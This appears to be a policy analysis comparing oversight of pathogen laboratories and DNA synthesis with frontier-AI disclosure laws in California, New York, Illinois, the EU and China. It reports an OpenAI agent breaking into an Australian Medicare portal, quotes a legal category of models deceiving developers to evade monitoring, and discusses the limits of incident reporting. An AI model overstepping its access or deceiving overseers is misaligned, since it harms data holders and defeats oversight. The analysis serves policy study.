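The FBI check is an electronic search for legal grounds to refuse access. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully and six had serious criminal convictions. The others were users of illegal drugs, one person under indictment and one whom a court or similar body had judged mentally unfit. The regulator can use this search to keep out people with a record, but can learn very little from it about the intentions of a scientist without one.

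Eight of the 14 matters the programme passed to the FBI were losses that came down to record-keeping, such as a laboratory using up a sample without updating its inventory. The rest included a suspicious email and a trespasser who did not reach the registered rooms. Inspectors who spend much of their time comparing records with the contents of freezers will mostly find discrepancies between the two, so these cases are weak evidence that the laboratories are honest. Because microbes reproduce, even a correct count of vials can't prove that nobody has taken a little from one of them.

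The programme does better with accidents. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that covers anything from a spill to a needle injury. Of these, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, which must report if they find a select agent, for instance in a patient's sample. Laboratories offered health checks or treatment to 945 people after these incidents, and nobody fell ill. Unlike a thief, a worker who has an accident has a good reason to report it, since they may need treatment.

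Regulators can also miss forgotten samples. People have found select agents at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of an official notice. Some samples belonged to scientists who had left, and others had labels with obsolete names. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a special form for such finds and a clear duty to report them immediately. That should give the agencies better figures, though only on finds that people are willing to report.

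Dowd (2026), in *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny*, reports that customs officers at an airport in Detroit stopped two scientists from Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a federal site in Montana that works with Ebola. Prosecutors say the men hid 113 vials in a case of testing equipment and lied about it. No court has convicted them. The FBI examined 20 vials and identified inactivated mpox virus in 17, so the danger to the public was probably small. If the allegations are true, border officers rather than laboratory inspectors discovered that two government scientists were trying to bring in undeclared samples.

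### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, produced anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation to kill them and supplied them to other laboratories. The treatment did not always work. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, one Dugway laboratory made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The shipments averaged nearly one a week for almost the whole time that the Select Agent Program had existed.

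U.S. Army investigators wrote that the live anthrax spores came from 17 production lots and reached all 50 states and nine foreign countries. An earlier Pentagon review, in July 2015, gave a much lower count of 86 recipients, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

The Pentagon reviewers concluded that the procedures were wrong, though staff had apparently followed them correctly. Inside Defense lists the weak points as the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination. CIDRAP's account emphasizes the test most, because a good one would have caught an inadequate dose before anything left the building. But Army investigators could not tell whether even a newer test would have found the surviving spores, or whether damaged spores had recovered after testing.

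An inspector who compared the staff's work with their written instructions would therefore have found nothing wrong. Requiring approval for transfers didn't help, because the requirement applies only to live agents and Dugway believed it was sending dead ones. The Defense Department had inspected some of its high-risk laboratories irregularly or not at all, and did not check that faults stayed fixed.

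PBS reports that a customer, a commercial laboratory in Maryland, discovered live bacteria when it tested a shipment. The same test would have worked in 2004, and it required no power to search anyone.

The army's report described the shipments as a serious breach of regulations that had not endangered the public. They were also accidents that nobody was trying to hide. The system missed 575 of them, so it is hard to be confident that it would catch one that somebody was trying to hide. A thief might, however, leave traces that an honest mistake does not, such as an unexplained visit to a freezer room.

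CDC's 2024 proposals dealt with part of the problem. A laboratory would have to show, with its own test data, that its method of killing an agent works. The proposals also defined a follow-up test to confirm that treated samples contain nothing live. These changes are sensible, but they came after the failure and would mainly help inspectors detect the same kind of mistake again.

### The laboratory in Reedley

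In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building and safety codes in the small Californian city of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside, workers were packing pregnancy tests. She also found laboratory mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", and a refrigerator marked "Ebola", according to the Los Angeles Times article *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026).

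CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents on the premises, including dengue, rubella and hepatitis B and C, but nobody tested the vials. Few of these agents are on the select agent list, so a private firm can keep most of them without registering with the programme. Ebola is on the list, so whether the owner had broken the programme's rules may have depended on whether one Ebola label was accurate.

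Local officials had trouble finding anyone to take charge. California Insider's *Outrage Grows Over CDC Inaction on Chinese Biolab in California*, citing a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says no single authority could deal with everything in the building. The CDC responded only after local officials asked their congressman, Jim Costa, to step in.

Prosecutors ended up using the law on fraud and medical devices. In 2026 a jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. Nine were for wire fraud or conspiring to commit it, two for distributing adulterated and misbranded devices and one for lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Zhu's company had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million, falsely claiming they were American-made and FDA-authorised. Prosecutors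 did not charge Zhu with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer has denied that he ran one. He was still awaiting sentence in late October after another delay, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

Harper was probably not the first outsider to see the pathogens. KTNV reports that a dissatisfied customer had sued the company, and that the suit led to a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno. The inspectors found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers in refrigerators. But the lawsuit was about COVID tests, and the company moved to Reedley and changed its name. An inspection is of limited use when the inspectors are there to look for something else, even if they see something alarming.

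Federal law has changed little since. After the verdict, Congressman Jim Costa's office was still calling for Congress to pass the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act. In February 2026, investigators searched a house in Las Vegas that held another suspected laboratory, after a tip from somebody who worked there. Property records linked the house to one of Zhu's aliases.

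Equipment is another gap, and the government has contributed to it. In October 2026 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* publicised a GAO finding that federal agencies had sold surplus laboratory equipment to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The equipment was sensitive enough to need an export licence.

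The trial evidence in the Reedley case pointed to a fraudulent business, not a weapons project. The case clearly shows that regulators can be unaware of a laboratory, but it is weak evidence that such laboratories pose the dangers people fear. Requiring every private laboratory with infectious material to register would give prosecutors a suitable charge. It would not have led regulators to the warehouse, because a company that changes its name to escape a lawsuit is unlikely to register.

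### How synthesis screening works

A regulator doesn't need to find a hidden laboratory if the laboratory has to buy something from a company the regulator already knows. This is the idea behind synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA and RNA check their orders.

When a customer orders a gene, the supplier's software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. A specialist reviews any close match, because dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with ordinary ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the organisation is real and whether it has a plausible use for the order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of the Ebola genome, so a match alone is not enough reason to refuse an order. The supplier can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse, and can alert the authorities.

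Sequence screening and customer screening partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Sequence screening doesn't require knowing the customer's motives, while customer screening may catch a suspicious buyer whose order looks harmless. Both depend on the supplier, though, and thorough checks cost money and annoy good customers, so a firm that skips them can sell faster and more cheaply. Screening also doesn't stop people from obtaining a natural microbe from a patient, an animal or a freezer, and it becomes harder once customers can make DNA with their own benchtop machines.

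### Which governments require it

Large suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance asking suppliers to check both customers and sequences, but the guidance was not legally binding.

In April 2024 the White House science office published a stronger framework, which would require researchers with federal money to buy from suppliers that declared they were screening. The penalty would apply to the buyer's grant, so the government could influence suppliers without new power over them. But on 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add ways of enforcing it. The deadline passed without a replacement, so for a time laboratories and suppliers had no settled federal standard to follow.

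A newer U.S. DNA screening policy has the same basic limit. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a workable system for federally funded science and says that Congress would have to cover everyone else. A privately funded company has no grant to lose, so it can still choose a supplier that does not screen orders. Private firms are the group that domestic regulation needs to reach.

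Congress is considering two bills. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, H.R. 3029 would provide for the development of voluntary standards, and a House committee approved it in April 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a stricter bill, S. 3741, in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would have the Commerce Department require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a testing site for screening tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and require the government to look for gaps in its existing powers.

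Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress supporting compulsory screening. Scientists, national security officials and executives of gene synthesis companies also signed.

 

The letter warned that AI might "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted this passage to the White House science office. The letter acknowledged that many large suppliers already screen and keep records, but argued that voluntary adoption leaves gaps. The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, at little expense to themselves, though they could still be right. The suppliers who signed were asking for rules on themselves, but a supplier that already pays for screening has an interest in making its competitors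 pay too.

Other governments have also moved slowly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding duties for suppliers, but the European Parliament and member governments must adopt it before those duties can apply. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, provides for tracing purchases of listed equipment and biological materials but does not set out a procedure for screening DNA orders.

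A strict American law could still affect foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if companies had to screen to sell in the United States, many might screen everywhere, without a treaty. Supporters of certification hope to get the same kind of leverage from trade. The law would have the most effect on suppliers that want American customers, and none on a foreign supplier that sells only in its home market.

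### How suppliers have done in tests

In the best-known test, described in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The buyers were experts in screening, so the result is a poor guide to how an ordinary criminal would fare. But a supplier's declaration that it screens orders clearly isn't enough to show that its screening works.

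In a 2025 paper in Science, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft tested screening software, rather than suppliers, using potentially harmful sequences that existed only on computers. The tools initially missed many of the sequences, but after an upgrade they caught on average about 97% of those most likely to work. This suggests that developers can quickly fix a known weakness, but it doesn't show whether a supplier's staff will act on a warning or notice a suspicious customer.

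Hopkins recommends building on NIST's screening benchmarks and expanding the independent companies that screen on suppliers' behalf. A common benchmark would at least let a regulator compare one supplier's software with another's.

### What would count as evidence of catching misuse

A long period without a known theft is weak evidence of how well oversight works. Suppose somebody deliberately misuses a registered laboratory once every five years on average, or about four times in twenty years. If oversight catches half of such cases, there is a 14% chance that it will catch none in twenty years. If it catches only a tenth, the chance is 67%. If misuse were that common, twenty years without a detected case would somewhat favour the view that oversight catches few cases. But the record would look the same if there had been no misuse at all.

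A regulator can find out much faster by running tests. It could place a hundred realistic orders that suppliers should refuse, without warning them, and publish how many they stopped. It would have to mix in legitimate orders, because otherwise a supplier could get a perfect score by refusing everybody. In registered laboratories, it could arrange with the director for a vial to go missing or for an unapproved person to ask for access, and see who noticed and how long it took.

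Hidden laboratories are harder to test for, but two separate searches would give a rough estimate of their number. Suppose one team follows up tips and finds 20 unregistered laboratories, while another studies equipment purchases and finds 30. If six appear on both lists, the second team found 30% of the first team's laboratories. If it also found 30% of all unregistered laboratories, there are about 100 in total, and about 56 of them are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because an owner who is careful about one kind of trace is likely to be careful about the other.

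It would also help to know how each serious case came to light. A customer discovered the problem at Dugway, a city employee found the Reedley laboratory, and a tip led to the house in Las Vegas. These cases are famous partly because the regulators missed them, and the Select Agent Program may have stopped others. Its annual report gives the number of matters it refers to the FBI and what they were about. If the program also published how many of these began with an inspector's suspicion, and how many of those proved deliberate, outsiders could start to judge whether inspections find more than poor record-keeping.

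## Can a regulator see what AI developers do?

American inspectors visit a registered pathogen laboratory about every 14 months and can turn up unannounced. No American state has given its officials a similar right to enter an AI company or test its models. California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. The European Union and China have given their regulators wider powers to demand information.

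### What the five laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

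Suppose a large developer finishes a frontier model, uses it internally for six months and then sells access to it. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

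During the six months of internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. It sends these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. By the release date, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Sofi's view that these laws do not specifically cover weapons tests is therefore only partly right. California doesn't tell a company which tests to run, but if a company assesses under its framework whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, it must publish a summary of the result.

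New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's definitions and duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers must also register with a new state office, name their main owners and pay the office's costs.

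Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first American law to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Incident reporting appears to start in 2027, because the enrolled text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays only the framework and the audits and sets no separate date for incident reports. However, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reporting among the 2028 duties.

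The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice interprets that phrase as two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

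China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 15 August 2023 |
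| What is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models; extra duties normally start above 10²⁵ | Generative AI services for the public |
| Main disclosures | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries of internal risks | Same, plus registration and owners | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Technical documentation; public summary of training data; risk assessments for the most capable models | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
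| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Prompt reports of illegal content |
| Power to demand documents | None in the act | Office can add reporting duties | Redacted audit report | Yes | Yes |
| Power to test models | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Yes | Can inspect services and require technical help |
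| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties under other laws; suspension of service |

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The main penalty clauses in all three American laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in yearly revenue that trained a frontier model and hid a serious incident would break SB 53, but the act provides no fine for companies that small.

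### What officials can check for themselves

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may be out of date before they take effect. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while public bodies verify what the companies say.

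California relies much more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. Its officials can check whether a company has published a framework and whether its release report covers the required subjects, but SB 53 does not let them demand the underlying test results, question the engineers or run the model. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the act does not require it to show that version to an official who asks. The attorney general might obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would usually need some reason to start one.

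Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions, but that managing the risk requires proven capabilities and verified compliance. This is a little harsh, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it, which makes its published intentions enforceable.

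Each company writes the promises in its own framework. One might say that it will "consider biological risks before major releases". Another might promise to have an outside laboratory run a particular test, and to delay the release if the model scores above 20%. The second company has given the attorney general something to check, and has taken on more legal risk by doing so. Either company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York asks for frameworks that describe a company's practices "in detail", which may help a little.

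AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, since developers may have a better one next year. But it is a weaker reason to deny officials the results of whatever test a company has chosen, because a power to ask for documents doesn't go out of date in the same way.

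According to ZwillGen, California's SB 53 left out the yearly audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that were in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Illinois has now adopted both requirements.

The Illinois auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These are useful protections, but the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. It can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

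*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits will check companies against their own standards. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were too easy. According to National Law Review's table, officials will receive the full audit reports, but under the enrolled text the company sends them a redacted copy, and if they request access they get only a version with permitted redactions. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public disclosure, so lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain one.

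New York's office can do more to find out what developers are doing. It can add reporting duties by regulation, and large developers must send it quarterly summaries of internal risks unless it agrees otherwise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. But the act doesn't give the centre any right of access, so it will have to test models that are already available or ask companies for help.

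The office is also very new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, although staff from the state's financial regulator were already working on the law and more recruits were due. By late November the registration portal was open and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford this, so registration will depend more on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the state than on the penalty.

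The European Commission has the strongest powers of the five regulators to examine a model's dangerous capabilities. It can request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them.

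Chinese officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithm. A 2024 Chinese standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, indicates what they look for. Under it, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. The Interim Measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so this filing system would not require a company to report a powerful internal model, though Beijing may have other ways of finding out about it. The American state laws require more on internal use.

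Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a false statement can still report it as a violation under California's general whistleblower law. It is less clear what protects an engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

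The public knows very little about how well incident reporting worked in California's first year. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised report on incidents every year, but only from 1 January 2027. New York's similar duty begins in 2028, and Illinois's first report is due by 1 January 2029. For now, outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and release reports, but they can't tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

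### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

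This looks like an argument for strict deadlines. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 30 June, for instance, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 July and California's 15-day rule would have required one by 15 July. But SB 53 was already in force, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach at all. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
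- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A breach with minor direct effects does not fit the first three. It would fit the fourth only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI, and an agent can break into somebody else's computer without doing that. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped either.

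The Australian government might not have learned of even a covered incident. A developer normally sends its report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The act lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The 24-hour rule requires the developer to tell the appropriate authority, which could perhaps be a foreign one, but it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

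The EU's rules might have worked better if the portal had been in Europe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a leak of health data. The code of practice also gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

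All these deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the problem. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can have longer to report an incident than one that monitors them well. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but that still depends on someone monitoring the agents.

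Ziosi and colleagues list unauthorised access to outside databases among the once-hypothetical risks that have now been documented. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and say California must ensure the government receives enough information about them. The obvious change would be to make unauthorised entry into an outside computer system reportable even if nobody is hurt. This might produce many trivial reports, but California could limit the requirement to systems that hold sensitive data or provide essential services.

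New York may be able to close this gap sooner, because its office can add reporting duties by regulation. California's yearly review of definitions covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident".

Sharing reports between states would also help. For an incident covered by both laws, New York could have a report 12 days before California's deadline. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Both states would then have the same information at about the same time, though neither would learn about incidents outside the shared definition.

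### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded in November that it had understated how much AI research at the company was accelerating. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

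A regulator would want to know this, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues list the possibility of AI fully automating AI research among the problems California will have to deal with. But an official who read only the August report would have had Anthropic's account and no figures to compare it with.

SB 53's ban on false statements would probably not have helped. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but not reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can underestimate its own rate of progress without lying, and METR's criticism does not show that Anthropic lied.

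Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern, because publishing a guide to faster AI research might make everyone less safe. The same information would also be valuable to competitors. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

A company can show evidence to a regulator without revealing it to competitors. Bank supervisors, for example, routinely see confidential records. California and New York accept confidential incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, but the company writes those summaries, so an understated risk estimate would probably be understated there too. An official would need the data behind the estimate to find the mistake.

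From 2028, an Illinois auditor might see that data. But the auditor will have to decide whether the company has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, and could do that without independently estimating how fast research is moving. The EU's power to request documents seems more useful than its power to test models, because the evidence of acceleration is in a company's research records, and an evaluator who had only the finished model would not see it.

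METR's work shows that outside specialists can learn a good deal from a developer's internal data and publicly disagree with the developer afterwards. But METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. A developer with something to hide could refuse, and no American state has given its own officials the access that Anthropic gave a private organisation. Koonin's proposal for supervisors in continuous contact with AI firms would come closer to providing that access.

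### Why many Claude models may fall below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, most of its new models in 2026 were not legally frontier models.

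Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but most duties apply to individual models. SB 53 requires release reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, and a developer's framework and mandatory incident reports have to cover only frontier models. The act encourages companies to report incidents with other general-purpose models but does not require it. A developer could train one model above the threshold, register in New York, and then release smaller and better models without having to publish a release report on any of them.

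A developer might publish reports on its smaller models anyway, as many did before these laws existed, but the state could not fine the developer for leaving something out.

The whistleblower rules are broader. They protect employees of frontier developers who report dangers from general-purpose models of any size. For example, they could protect an employee on Anthropic's safety team who warned California about a model on which the company had no duty to report.

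The method of counting matters too. All three states include the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law). Take a hypothetical model with these costs:

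| Activity | Operations | In the states' count | In the EU's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training data with an older model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Yes |
| **Total** | | **9 × 10²⁵** | **1.1 × 10²⁶** |

On a literal reading, this model is just under the states' threshold. If the developer added another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total counted under the states' laws would rise to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered, even if it had changed very little. A state regulator might argue that generating the data was part of training, but the developer could point out that the statute lists several activities and data generation is not one of them.

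The EU would cover this model by either count, because it presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives 10²⁵ as the threshold for all general-purpose models, but the EU AI Act uses it only for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

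The American states have no other way to cover a model trained with too few operations to meet their threshold, because their revenue test only decides which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. China avoids this problem by applying its filing rules to services that are public and could influence opinion, but a dangerous model that is not public can fall outside those rules altogether.

The problem will probably grow as algorithms improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. In two years, they could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a tenth of the state threshold. The best models may also use more computation, so some will still be covered, but the law will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models.

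Mondaq cites analysts who expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have typically been too high, so these forecasts may also be too high if they rest on outside estimates. If outside experts can't tell whether a model is above the threshold, a state official enforcing it without access to the company's records probably can't either.

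California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would bring in many more models. At the rate assumed earlier for a data centre with 10,000 chips, a developer could reach the threshold in about 29 days instead of 290. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. But a lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improved.

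A better law would probably keep the computation threshold for deciding which companies are covered, but apply the reporting duties to every general-purpose model that a covered company releases or uses widely. To avoid pointless paperwork, it could exempt models that are clearly weaker than one the company has already assessed. Somebody would then have to compare the models' abilities, which is harder than adding up operations but would show what the models can do.

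New York's office could start by using its disclosure form to ask large developers how many operations they used to train each model and how they counted them. Developers must provide all the information the form requires, so the office would at least know which models were just below the threshold.

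## Can a government stop a firm lawfully and in time?

The state disclosure laws let officials fine an AI developer for hiding a danger, but a developer that reports the danger honestly can still release the model. Federal law also had no procedure designed for blocking an AI release. But in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline, about a day after senior officials heard of a problem.

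### The order, the letter and the shutdown

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough for the framework to cover. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

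On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws. The agencies still had until 1 August to finish their test, so neither model had an agreed standard to meet.

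On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times (2026) reprinted a Bloomberg report based on a copy of it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. That day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing both models for all users. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

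On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 was back in public use the next day.

### Two accounts of 24 hours

The dates and main terms of the letters are well established. The events just before the first letter are less certain, because most accounts come from unnamed people who are defending one side.

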